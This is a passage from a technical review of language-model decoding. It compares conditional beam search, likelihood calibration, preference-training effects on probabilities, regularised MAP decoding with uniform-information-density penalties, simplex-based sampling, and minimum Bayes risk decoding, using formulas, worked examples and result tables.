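In the translation test, the classifier predicted how many tokens remained. The baseline was a cruder method that forbids the end-of-text token until the target length and then forces it. At the length of the human reference and a beam width of 5, conditional search found the more probable output for 62.5% of sentences and the cruder method for 26.4%. Conditional search also scored higher on BLEURT, at 63.9 to 59.9, while the BLEU scores were almost level, at 17.3 and 17.4. The cruder method often cut sentences off, producing outputs such as "Andrada said: 'It's". Here a better search for probable text produced better text, the reverse of the beam search curse. However, both methods took their target lengths from the reference, so a translation system in practical use would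 need another way to choose the length.

The second test used LLaMA-7B without instruction tuning. Yoshida and colleagues generated answers to about 14,000 instructions with beam search and scored them with a reward model. They labelled an answer good if it was not empty and scored above a fixed threshold, then trained the classifier on these labels. 82.4% of the answers fell short of this standard. On 248 new instructions, three human raters preferred conditional beam search 55.0% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5%, with the rest ties. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred conditional beam search by 56.9% to 26.2%. When ordinary beam search produced a non-empty answer, the reward model still scored the conditional one higher 59.9% of the time and lower 19% of the time, so the gain did not come only from avoiding empty answers.

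The use of a reward model weakens this experiment as evidence for the mode. A classifier that recognised only blanks, loops and copies would test whether the most probable of the remaining outputs are good. Because this classifier was trained on reward scores, it also steers the search towards outputs the reward model scores highly, so some of the improvement may come from the reward and not from the probability. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment suggestive. They also compared their method only with ordinary beam search, which is a weak baseline on open-ended requests.

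### Whether noise is the right diagnosis

In *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) accepts that noise plays a part in the mode's inadequacy but doubts that it is the main cause. He cites an experiment by Xing Shi, Yijun Xiao and Kevin Knight, whose translation models still gave blank outputs a higher probability than the reference after the researchers removed blanks from the training data. He also objects that the noise argument rests on the assumption that the model has seen many outputs for each input, when it has usually seen only one, and none for a new input.

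Eikema's own hypothesis, which he did not test, is that a model can handle new inputs only by treating different contexts as alike. Suppose a network represents "He painted the old" and "She looked at the colourful" in nearly the same way, because "house" and "fence" can follow both. The word "sky", which suits the second, then gains some probability after the first. Small errors like this would occur at every token and multiply over a sentence, spreading probability thinly across many possible outputs. Eikema concludes that good modes are possible but that we should not expect them on unfamiliar inputs.

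The two accounts are compatible. Spreading probability over many good outputs makes each one less probable, and even a little noise is then enough to make a bad output the most probable. Conditioning could work under either account if the classifier detects the bad outputs. Its drawback is that someone must know in advance what the failures look like, and the move from translation to LLaMA revealed several new ones.

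### Training the probabilities to rank outputs

The second kind of repair trains the model on comparisons between outputs and doesn't require a list of failures. In *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) note that most training sets contain one correct output per input. A model can learn from this data that the output is plausible, but the data doesn't compare it with other outputs. They added a training stage called sequence-likelihood calibration (SLiC) to supply the comparison.

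1. Fine-tune a model on the task as usual.
2. Have it generate several candidates for each training input.
3. Score each candidate by its similarity to the reference. The score compares the model's own internal representations of the two texts, over spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens.
4. Continue training, so that candidates closer to the reference become more probable than those further from it.

They tried four losses for the last step, and the best was the rank loss. For a better candidate y₊ and a worse one y₋, it is

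L = max(0, β − log p(y₊ | x) + log p(y₋ | x)).

With β = 1, the loss is 3 when the better candidate scores −12 and the worse one scores −10. The loss reaches zero once the better candidate scores 1 higher than the worse one, so training stops widening the gap at that point. A second term penalises the model for moving far from its fine-tuned predictions, but about 85% of the gain remained without it.

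Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summarisation with models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters. They measured quality with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Before calibration, quality peaked and then declined as the number of candidates grew, as in translation. After calibration, it kept rising up to 20 candidates, the most they tried. Length normalisation also became almost unnecessary. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a ROUGE score based on single words changed as follows:

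| Model | Without length normalisation | With length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 39.37 | 44.74 |
| Fine-tuned and calibrated | 46.44 | 46.49 |

Repetition also fell. On summaries of Reddit posts, 0.90% of outputs from the uncalibrated model with length normalisation contained an immediate repeat, compared with 0.03% from the calibrated model without length normalisation. The gains held at every model size but varied between tasks. With the largest model, the single-word score rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN and the Daily Mail, but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSUM, a set of one-sentence news summaries.

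These results show that output quality doesn't have to decline as the beam widens, but not that the calibrated models have good modes. A search with 20 candidates is far from exact, and training compared only outputs that the model already tended to produce. The test also favors the method, because the training signal and ROUGE both reward similarity to a reference.

Calibration also changes what the probabilities mean. A sequence probability originally estimates how often people would write a given text, but after calibration it is partly a quality score. Maximising it is then closer to maximising a utility that training has built into the model. This approach keeps MAP decoding but implies that the original probabilities were the wrong thing to maximise.

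### When a higher probability stops helping

Developers now do something similar on a larger scale when they train models on human preferences. In direct alignment algorithms, each training example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the loss adjusts their probabilities without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

L = −log σ(β Δ),

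where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Δ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since the start of training, minus the change in the rejected answer's.

DPO therefore rewards relative change and does not guarantee that the preferred answer ends up more probable. Suppose the preferred answer starts at a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one at −40, and training moves them to −52 and −48. Then Δ = −2 − (−8) = 6, and the loss has fallen. But the preferred answer has become less probable, and it is still less probable than the rejected one.

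Both things happen in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the first likelihood displacement. It can be harmless, but when the two answers were similar in meaning, the probability often moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) documents the second. Many leading models of the time ranked the preferred answer first 19 to 59 percentage points less often than perfect training on their objective would have achieved, and DPO rarely reversed a ranking that was wrong at the start. *SimPO* (2024) uses a loss based directly on each answer's average log-probability per token, an idea close to SLiC's. So preference training does not by itself make probability a reliable ranking of answers.

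Raising the probability of preferred answers also doesn't always improve the model. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, with a variant called IPO, and with a hinge loss taken from later work on SLiC. They compared the log-probability of preferred answers on held-out data with the models' chance of beating GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models on 433 prompts, as judged by a reward model. The best models usually gave preferred answers a mid-range probability and a mid-range lead over rejected ones. A curve with a single bend fitted the 7-billion-parameter results with about 24% less error than a straight line. Adding a term to the loss to keep the preferred answers probable didn't remove the problem.

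Shi and colleagues attribute this to diversity. Models that gave the preferred answers somewhat less probability wrote more varied text and did better on new prompts, up to a point. That point often came when the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens began to fall, or when those ten tokens began to lose probability to the rest of the vocabulary. On two sets of trivia questions, however, models that gave the preferred answers more probability were also more accurate. This matches the earlier evidence that probability is a better guide where there are few good answers.

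The study compares different models, all of which sampled their answers to the 433 prompts. It therefore doesn't show that a given model's more probable answers are worse, which is the claim that matters for MAP decoding. It does count against the simplest repair, in which training keeps raising the probability of good answers and lowering that of bad ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a related limit in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, where DPO, IPO and SLiC all over-optimised as training took the models further from where they began.

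### The modes of instruction-tuned models

Alpaca and Guanaco are small models from 2023. Later evidence on instruction-tuned models is less direct, because it concerns how concentrated their probabilities are and not what their modes contain. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the effective number of possible next tokens at each step. Instruction tuning and preference training together reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and by as much as a factor of 10 at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2.

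By the noise argument, a lower branching factor should make the mode much safer. A 100-token answer with a branching factor of 2.4 has effectively 2.4¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁸, versions, so ten bad outputs would need a combined probability of only about 10⁻³⁷ for one of them to be the mode. Halving the branching factor to 1.2 leaves about 83 million versions and raises that threshold to roughly one in 8 million. This rough calculation treats all the versions as equally probable, but it shows that a modest concentration of probability at each token has a large effect over a whole answer. It also suggests that a very rare failure could still be the mode when answers are long.

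Concentration also makes the choice of decoder less important. Yang and colleagues compared a mild sampling setting with unrestricted sampling on science and mathematics questions. With unrestricted sampling, the accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while that of its instruction-tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. A smaller instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was more sensitive to the change, falling from 63.0% to 50.5%.

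Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model onto predictable paths that the base model already contained. When a small tuned model supplied occasional words, such as "Sure", to a large base model, the base model's branching factor fell too. If they are right, the good modes were already in the base model, as Yoshida and colleagues argue. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that when models had to pick a number, tuning concentrated the answers in every pair of models, sometimes almost entirely on one number. The base model's probabilities did not predict which number it would be, so at least for this task, tuning had created a new mode.

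A sharper distribution can also be less accurate. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce answers with stated frequencies and measured how far the results were from the target, using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families were further from the target than their base models, by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 respectively. The base models were not reliable either. Tuning increased the error even for Mistral, whose developers describe no reinforcement learning from human feedback. This may not matter to someone who wants one good answer, but it matters more for methods that treat a model's samples as evidence of what other good answers would look like.

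## Regularised MAP decoding: adding a penalty to log-probability

Regularised MAP decoding subtracts a penalty from each output's log-probability without changing the model. It is simpler than conditional search, which needs a classifier that recognises bad outputs, and calibration, which needs further training. Translation systems already used such penalties to correct for length when Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, showed that exact search with a suitable penalty returns the same output as beam search. They took this as a clue to why text from beam search is better than the mode.

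### The objective and its early forms

Regularised MAP decoding returns

ŷ = argmax over y of [log p(y | x) − λ R(y)].

R(y) is the penalty, which grows with some unwanted property of the output, and λ sets its weight. Setting λ = 0 gives MAP decoding. A negative penalty is a reward, so the same formula can include a reward model's score.

The length reward sets R(y) = −|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens, including the end-of-text token. Each token then adds λ to the score and subtracts its own surprisal, so a longer output scores higher if its extra tokens have an average surprisal below λ. This offsets the bias towards short outputs, but if the model falls into a loop in which every token has a surprisal below λ, each repetition raises the score, and only a cap on length stops the text from growing.

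Length normalisation, the more common correction, divides the log-probability by |y|. It fits the general form with λ = 1 and R(y) = (1 − 1/|y|) log p(y | x). If an empty translation has a log-probability of −8 and a ten-token translation has −9.5, MAP decoding returns the empty one. Per token, the scores are −8 and −0.95, so length normalisation returns the ten-token translation. Length normalisation also favours padding, because adding a token that is more predictable than the average so far raises the score.

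The coverage reward uses attention weights, which indicate how strongly a translation model draws on each source word when it writes each output token. If α_ij is the weight on source word i at output token j, the penalty is

R(y) = −Σ_i log min(1, Σ_j α_ij).

The penalty is zero for a source word whose weights add up to 1 or more, and 2.3λ for one whose weights add up to 0.1. This discourages translations that skip part of the source, like the German one that left out the councillor's party.

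Meister and colleagues regard these corrections as patches because decoders that use them still lose quality at large beam widths. They started instead from beam search, which already worked, and looked for the penalty that would reproduce it.

### The penalty behind greedy search

For greedy search, the simplest case of beam search, their penalty is

R_greedy(y) = Σ_t (u_t(y_t) − min over v of u_t(v))²,

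where u_t(v) is the surprisal of token v at step t. The gap in the brackets compares the chosen token with the most probable token available at that step. An output that always takes the most probable token has no penalty. Because of the square, one large gap costs more than several small ones with the same sum.

Suppose the smallest available surprisal is 0.9 at every step. The empty output is just the end-of-text token, with a surprisal of 8, so its penalty is (8 − 0.9)² = 50.41. A ten-token translation has nine tokens with a surprisal of 0.9 and one with 1.4, so its total surprisal is 9.5 and its penalty is (1.4 − 0.9)² = 0.25. Greedy search always takes the token with a surprisal of 0.9. If its translation is twelve tokens long, its total surprisal is 10.8 and its penalty is 0. The decoder chooses the output with the lowest total surprisal plus λ times the penalty.

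| Output | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 8.0 | 58.4 | 512.1 |
| Ten-token translation | 9.5 | 9.75 | 12.0 |
| Greedy output | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The ten-token translation scores higher than the empty output once λ exceeds 1.5/50.16, or about 0.03. The greedy output scores higher than the translation only when λ exceeds 1.3/0.25, or 5.2. Between these values, the objective selects the translation, which is neither the mode nor the greedy output.

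Meister and colleagues proved that as λ grows without bound, the output that maximises this objective is always the greedy one. They did this by comparing the two outputs step by step.

1. Both outputs begin with the same start-of-text symbol.
2. Suppose they agree on every token before step t. Both then face the same next-token distribution.
3. If the regularised output took anything but the most probable token at step t, it would have a positive gap there. As λ grows, the penalty for that gap would drive its score to minus infinity.
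4. The most probable token has no gap, so the regularised output must take it, as greedy search does. The outputs therefore agree at step t too, and by induction at every step.

Beam search keeps a set of k partial outputs, so the corresponding penalty scores whole sets. At each step, the penalty is the squared difference between the set's total surprisal and the lowest total that k one-token extensions of the previous set could have. Suppose k is 2 and the best extensions have surprisals of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.9. Beam search keeps the first two, which total 2.2. A set with the first and third totals 2.9, so its penalty is 0.7² = 0.49. As λ grows without bound, the best set is the one that beam search finds, and the decoder returns the most probable output in it. Searching over all possible sets would take far too much computation, so this version of the objective is used only for analysis.

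The theorem would also hold for any penalty that is zero for the greedy output and positive for every other output, such as a fixed penalty of 1. In the limit, log-probability no longer affects the choice. The theorem therefore can't show that beam search works well because of this particular penalty.

The penalty does, however, highlight that the mode, unlike the output of greedy search, can include a very improbable token if the rest of the text is short or predictable enough to make up for it. Meister and colleagues call this a compensatory decision. The empty translation is the extreme case, with a surprisal of 8 at the first step and none afterwards. A wider beam, like a lookahead search, finds more of these trade-offs.

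### Uniform information density

Meister and colleagues connect avoiding very surprising tokens to the uniform information density (UID) hypothesis from psycholinguistics, which holds that speakers who can choose between several grammatical ways to express the same message prefer the one that spreads information, measured as surprisal, most evenly across its words. For example, the word "that" is optional in "How big is the family that you cook for?" If the speaker leaves it out, "you" conveys both that a relative clause has begun and what its subject is. Including "that" spreads this information over two words.

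One explanation is that the effort of understanding a word rises faster than its surprisal. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, give the total effort for a text of N words as proportional to

Σ_t u_t^a + cN,

where a is greater than 1 and c is a fixed cost per word. With a = 2, a single word with a surprisal of 6 costs 36 + c, while two words with 3 each cost 18 + 2c. The extra word is worthwhile if c is less than 18.

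The link to beam search is that surprisal is never negative and the decoder keeps the total low. A text can then be very uneven only if it has a few highly surprising tokens, which are the ones that the greedy penalty charges for most. To test whether evenness matters in its own right, Meister and colleagues wrote four penalties that measure it in other ways. Applied to the earlier example, with the token of surprisal 1.4 somewhere in the middle of the translation, they give these values:

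| Penalty | What it measures | Empty output | Ten-token translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Average squared distance of surprisals from their mean | 0 | 0.02 |
| Local | Average squared change in surprisal from one token to the next | 64 | 0.13 |
| Maximum | The largest surprisal | 8 | 1.4 |
| Squared | Sum of the squared surprisals | 64 | 9.25 |

The variance and local penalties measure only how even the surprisals are, while the other two also rise when all the surprisals are high. The squared penalty equals the formula for reading effort with a = 2 and no fixed effort per word.

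Penalising uneven surprisals runs into a difficulty with the empty output, which has only one surprisal. A single value cannot vary, so the plain variance formula gives a penalty of zero. Meister and colleagues give the start-of-text symbol a surprisal of 0. The local penalty uses this value to calculate the first change, so the empty output's local penalty is 64. If the variance penalty also counted the symbol as a step, the empty output would have a variance of 16.

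The hypothesis also applies only to comparisons between sentences with the same content. Meister and colleagues argue that translation roughly meets this condition, because the probable outputs for one source sentence tend to have similar meanings. That is reasonable for paraphrases, but an empty output has no content, so the hypothesis is least convincing for the failure that most needed explaining.

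### Exact search and wide beams with a penalty

Meister and colleagues tested the penalties on German–English and English–French translation models. For exact search they used Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the partial output with the best score so far. When scores can only get worse as the text grows, the first complete output it selects is the best one. The variance and local penalties can fall as the text grows, so with these the search continued until no unfinished output could score better than the best complete one.

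With the greedy penalty, the BLEU score of exact search rose with λ and came close to that of the best beam search. This result matters more than the theorem because it holds at finite λ. It shows that exact search can produce good translations from a model whose most probable output is often empty, provided the objective is different. As λ rose, the surprisals within each sentence also became more even, and BLEU was higher where they were more even.

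Next, Meister and colleagues ran beam search at increasing widths on 1,000 English–French test sentences. The BLEU scores were as follows:

| Objective | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability alone | 36.42 | 36.30 | 32.83 | 14.66 |
| With squared penalty | 36.92 | 36.42 | 36.13 | 35.96 |
| With greedy penalty | 36.45 | 36.49 | 36.22 | 36.15 |
| With combined penalties | 36.69 | 36.65 | 36.48 | 36.35 |
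| With length normalisation | 36.02 | 35.94 | 35.80 | 35.11 |

The penalties almost remove the beam search curse. At a width of 500, the combined penalties score 21.69 points above log-probability alone. But they don't make wide beams useful. Every penalised objective still does slightly worse at a width of 500 than at 5, and at 500 none quite reaches the 36.42 that plain beam search achieves at a width of 5 with much less computation.

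Length normalisation raises the score at a beam width of 500 by 20.45 points, which is 94% of the gain from the combined penalties. The penalties therefore help mainly by ruling out outputs that are much too short, which length normalisation also does. They still score higher than length normalisation, by about 1.2 points at a width of 500 and 0.7 at a width of 5.

### Whether evenness is what helps

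Meister and colleagues predicted that all the penalties would perform about equally well if evenness makes text better, but the variance and local penalties, the purest measures of evenness, performed worst. Even with these two, quality fell much less at wide beams than it did with plain beam search. Meister and colleagues suggest that the two did worse because they don't also penalise high surprisal. The tuning of the combined objective is consistent with this, since the best of 50 trials with different weights gave the greedy penalty a weight of 5 and the squared penalty a weight of 2, and left out the other three.

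The relation between evenness and BLEU may also have a simpler explanation. Exact search without a penalty produces many empty translations, which have a very low BLEU score and a single large surprisal. Raising λ removes them, so the average translation becomes both better and more even, whether or not readers care about evenness. The case for evenness would be stronger if, among complete translations of similar length, the more even ones were better.

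A penalty on surprising tokens also does nothing to prevent repetition. In a loop, every token is highly predictable, so the surprisals are low and nearly equal, and all of these penalties are small even though the text is unreadable. The experiments could not reveal this because they covered only translation and measured quality only by BLEU.

Human ratings of dialogue support this doubt. Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023), in *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*, generated replies to 7,500 conversations with a version of GPT-2 and measured how evenly surprisal was spread within each reply, using its variance. Human replies were less even than any decoder's, and greedy search produced the most even replies. Raters then judged whether a sample of replies were relevant, interesting and likely to keep the conversation going. Evenness had no overall relation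 to these ratings. Among replies with similar average surprisal, raters tended to prefer the less even ones when that average was very low or very high. This preference is uncertain because some of the groups were small, one with only 12 replies. But the study gives no evidence that more even replies are better, and Venkatraman and colleagues propose unevenness as a possible remedy for the likelihood trap.

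The hypothesis has also had mixed support as an account of how people speak. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) had language models write alternatives to what speakers said in recorded conversations. Some alternatives kept the speaker's intended message, and others were only plausible continuations. Low total surprisal relative to the alternatives with the same message best predicted what people said. Evenness and length predicted their choices less well and less consistently. This gives some support to maximising probability once the message is fixed, but MAP decoding does not fix the message.

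In correct solutions to maths problems, the model's uncertainty seems to change smoothly from step to step but to be uneven over the whole solution. Gwak and colleagues had models write five solutions to each problem and measured the model's average uncertainty in each step. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, one 7-billion-parameter model was right 40% of the time. Choosing the solution with the fewest abrupt changes between steps raised this to 53%, and choosing the one that was most uneven overall raised it to 52%. Choosing the most even one lowered it to 33%. With another model and another competition, however, the most even solutions were right more often than the most uneven ones, by 27% to 18%. *Revisiting the UID Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) also found that overall unevenness predicted correct answers, but its results for smoothness between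 steps were mixed.

Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report in *The Density of Thought* (2026) that the direction of the relation depends on how the model was trained. The evidence is weak because they used only 60 problems and the signs in their results conflict with their own definition. They also tried to control evenness by inserting a corrective phrase whenever a solution became too uneven or too even, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 8.3%. They attribute the drop to the phrase interrupting the model's reasoning, so it is weak evidence about the effect of evenness.

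If evenness is only a safeguard against a model's bad choices, it may make output worse where good writing is uneven. Jon (2024), in *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?*, a thesis proposal, argues that beam search hides a weakness in planning. A model that planned well could choose a surprising word that fits the rest of the sentence, but current models choose such words badly, and beam search compensates by avoiding surprise. He expects this to harm poetry in particular. His early results include some evidence that translation systems make highly surprising texts like poems too even, though he calls the results inconclusive overall.

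These findings weaken UID as the explanation of why beam search works, but they do not undermine regularised MAP decoding as a method, because its penalty need not measure evenness. A narrower explanation fits the translation results just as well, which is that a narrow beam seldom keeps a very improbable token, and in these models outputs that begin with such a token are often cut short.

### Optimising the next-token distribution

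Work from 2026 applies the same kind of objective to single tokens. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, describe each decoding step as the choice of a distribution q from which to draw the next token. The probability simplex is the set of all such distributions, in other words all ways to assign non-negative numbers that add up to 1 to the tokens of the vocabulary. The decoder solves

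q* = argmax over q of [Σ_v q(v) s(v) − λ Ω(q)],

where s(v) is the model's score for token v, either its logit or its log-probability, and Ω is a penalty on the distribution. The decoder may also restrict q to certain tokens.

With λ = 0, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring token, which is greedy search. Meister and colleagues' objective instead gives greedy search when λ is infinite, because it penalises departures from the greedy choice.

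Temperature sampling follows from the penalty Ω(q) = Σ_v q(v) log q(v). This is the negative entropy of q, so it is lowest when q is uniform.

1. Add the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, with a multiplier η. The expression to maximise becomes Σ_v q(v) s(v) − λ Σ_v q(v) log q(v) − η (Σ_v q(v) − 1).
2. Set its derivative with respect to each q(v) to zero, which gives s(v) − λ (1 + log q(v)) − η = 0.
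3. Solve for the probability: q(v) = exp(s(v)/λ) × exp(−1 − η/λ). The second factor is the same for every token.
4. Choose that factor so that the probabilities sum to 1: q(v) = exp(s(v)/λ) / Σ_w exp(s(w)/λ).

This is the softmax with a temperature of λ. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 turned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With log-probabilities as scores and λ = 0.5, the objective reaches its maximum of −0.39 at these new probabilities, compared with −0.45 for plain sampling and −0.51 for greedy search.

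Top-k and top-p sampling solve the same problem with q restricted to the tokens they keep. A penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities gives sparsemax, which is similar to softmax but can assign improbable tokens a probability of exactly zero.

The framework shows how these decoders are related, but it doesn't show that any of them is good, because each is optimal only under the objective that defines it. It also works one token at a time, so a decoder can solve every step perfectly without making the whole output probable or useful.

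Ji and colleagues used the framework to design a new decoder for users who draw several samples per prompt. They call it Best-of-K, but unlike Best-of-N it does not choose among finished outputs. It changes the next-token distribution so that good alternatives are more likely to turn up at least once. A token with probability q(v) appears at least once in K draws with probability 1 − (1 − q(v))^K, so a token with a probability of 0.1 has a 65% chance in ten draws. The penalty is

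Ω(q) = KL(q ‖ p) − β Σ_v w(v) [1 − (1 − q(v))^K].

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the model's distribution p. The second rewards coverage of tokens with a large weight w(v). This optimisation problem has no closed-form solution, so the decoder improves q in a few small steps at every token.

On MATH500, with the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 0.9, the new decoder scored 71.6%, compared with 53.0% for ordinary sampling and 56.2% for top-k sampling. But 0.9 is a poor temperature for this model, and ordinary sampling scored 72.6% at 0.25. When each method uses its best temperature, and the new decoder also uses its best settings, its advantage over ordinary sampling on this test is 1.6 points. Across six combinations of two models and three benchmarks, the advantage ranges from −0.7 to 2.8 points. The new decoder's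 main benefit is therefore to make accuracy less sensitive to temperature.

The reason may be that the decoder in effect lowers the temperature. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by partly the same team, shows that with the KL term as the only penalty, the exact solution is again temperature sampling, with differences between scores multiplied by about 1 + 1/λ. For λ = 0.1, one of the settings in the MATH500 test, that divides the temperature by about 11, so a nominal 0.9 becomes roughly 0.08. Ordinary sampling at temperature 0.1 scored 72.2% in that test, close to the new decoder's 71.2% at a nominal 0.9 with this setting. This explanation is likely, because the coverage term had little weight in comparison, but it is not certain, because the decoder's few small steps only approximate the exact solution.

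The follow-up combines several penalties in a weighted sum and provides a software library for doing so. Ji, Khamis and colleagues tested it on instruction following, science questions, mathematics and programming, with a different model for each. They counted both how often a single sample was correct and how often at least one of 16 was. On MATH500, with the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B and top-k sampling at a temperature of 0.5, the results included these:

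| Penalty | One sample correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary top-k sampling | 59.8% | 90.0% |
| KL | 64.4% | 88.4% |
| Diversity | 56.0% | 91.0% |
| KL and diversity | 64.4% | 90.0% |

The diversity penalty is a version of the coverage term that favours tokens scoring moderately below the best one. Combining it with KL kept KL's single-sample accuracy and recovered part of the benefit of diversity. However, ordinary top-k sampling came close. At a temperature of 0.25, it scored 62.8% with one sample and 92.0% with 16, compared with 65.2% and 92.0% for the combination.

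The penalty strength, λ, still needs tuning. When λ rose from 0.5 to 2, single-sample accuracy with the diversity penalty alone fell from 62.4% to 39.8%, while the combination with KL reached 57.0% at λ = 2. In the main tests, penalties without a closed-form solution took 1.13 to 2.88 times as long as ordinary sampling.

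## Choosing the output with the highest expected utility

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares outputs with one another, whereas regularised MAP decoding adjusts the score of each output separately. MBR decoding returns the output that would be most useful on average if the correct answer were a random draw from the model's distribution. Researchers used the method for parsing and speech recognition in the 1990s and for machine translation from the early 2000s. It attracted new interest after Eikema and Aziz recommended it in 2020 as a replacement for MAP decoding.

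### The decision rule

Decision theory recommends that someone who is unsure of the facts choose the action with the highest expected utility. To find it, they multiply an action's utility in each possible case by the probability of that case and add up the results. For a decoder, the action is to return an output h, and the unknown fact is the correct answer y. Let u(h, y) be the utility of returning h when y is correct, and let the model's probabilities stand in for the unknown true ones. The expected utility of h is then

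μ(h) = Σ_y p(y | x) u(h, y),

and MBR decoding returns

ŷ = argmax over h of μ(h).

The name comes from stating the rule in terms of loss. Risk is expected loss, and minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility.

MAP decoding is the special case in which the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Every term in the sum except the one for y = h is then zero, so μ(h) = p(h | x).

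In the example with 49 outputs, suppose any two different paraphrases have a utility of 0.7 to each other and 0 to the empty output, and every output has a utility of 1 to itself. The empty output then scores 0.04 × 1 = 0.04. Each paraphrase scores 0.02 × 1 for itself and 47 × 0.02 × 0.7 for the others, a total of 0.678.

| Output | Expected utility, exact match | Expected utility, 0.7 between paraphrases |
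|---|---|---|
| Empty output | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Any paraphrase | 0.02 | 0.678 |

Both columns use the same model, and its most probable output is still the empty one. The result doesn't depend on setting the utility between paraphrases to exactly 0.7, since any value above about 0.021 would put them ahead.

### Estimating expected utility from samples

A real model has far too many outputs to sum over. The approximation that Eikema and Aziz proposed in 2020 draws N outputs by plain sampling and uses them twice. Each one is a candidate that the decoder might return, and each one is also a pseudo-reference, a stand-in for the unknown correct answer. The estimate for a candidate h is its average utility against the pseudo-references:

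μ̂(h) = (1/N) Σ_n u(h, y⁽ⁿ⁾).

The formula contains no probabilities because probable outputs turn up more often among the samples. For this reason the decoder keeps duplicates.

Suppose ten samples from the 49-output model include one empty output and nine different paraphrases. The empty output scores 1/10 = 0.1, and each paraphrase scores (1 + 8 × 0.7)/10 = 0.66. The empty output could score highest only if at least half of the samples were empty, which would happen about once in 46,000 runs. By comparison, a single sample used directly as the output would be empty once in 25 runs.

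The candidates need to include at least one very good output, while the pseudo-references need to represent the model's whole distribution. Eikema and Aziz (2021) therefore generated the two sets separately in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*. Candidates can come from top-p sampling or beam search, which often produce better texts than plain sampling. Pseudo-references should be plain samples, because generating them with the other methods gave biased estimates of expected utility.

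Separating the candidates from the pseudo-references also reduces computation. With N outputs in both roles, the decoder must compute the utility N² times, which is slow if the utility is itself a neural network. In translation between English and German, Romanian and Nepali, 405 samples in both roles required 164,025 comparisons per sentence. Using 1,005 candidates and only 100 pseudo-references required 100,500 comparisons and gave better translations for all three language pairs. A coarse-to-fine version reduces computation further by using a faster metric to shortlist candidates and the slower one to choose among them.

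In these experiments, quality measured by BEER, the utility metric, rose steadily as the number of samples grew from 30 to 405, with no counterpart to the beam search curse. BLEU scores rose at a similar rate, even though BLEU was not used as the utility.

### Expert ratings of improbable translations

BEER and BLEU mostly reward shared wording. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to use neural metrics as the utility. The researchers trained models to translate between English and German on about 57 million sentence pairs. They drew 1,000 plain samples for each test sentence, which required a million comparisons. Nine professional translators then marked the errors in the chosen translations. A major error counted 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so a lower score is better.

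chrF counts shared character sequences, YiSi compares vector representations of the words, and BLEURT, which appears in two versions, is a learned metric. The results for English to German were as follows:

| Translation | BLEU | Average log-probability | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 4 | 34.3 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with sentence-level BLEU | 34.7 | −11.2 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | −13.2 | 2.139 |
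| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | −11.4 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 29.2 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 25.4 | −24.4 | 1.661 |
| Human translator | 31.5 | −38.0 | 0.388 |

Only the two BLEURT versions were significantly better than beam search. The translations chosen with BLEURT 0.2 had an average log-probability 12.9 lower than the beam search outputs, which corresponds to being about 400,000 times less probable. The human translations were even less probable. The better system's BLEU score was almost nine points lower, so anyone judging by BLEU would have rejected it. Major errors involving inappropriate terms fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. From German to English, the error score fell from 0.345 to 0.272, but the difference was not significant.

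The translations chosen with BLEURT 0.1 were rated slightly higher than these and were also more probable, so low probability does not explain why these translations were good. But when Freitag and colleagues reduced the number of samples, keeping a random selection gave better results than keeping those with the highest log-probability.

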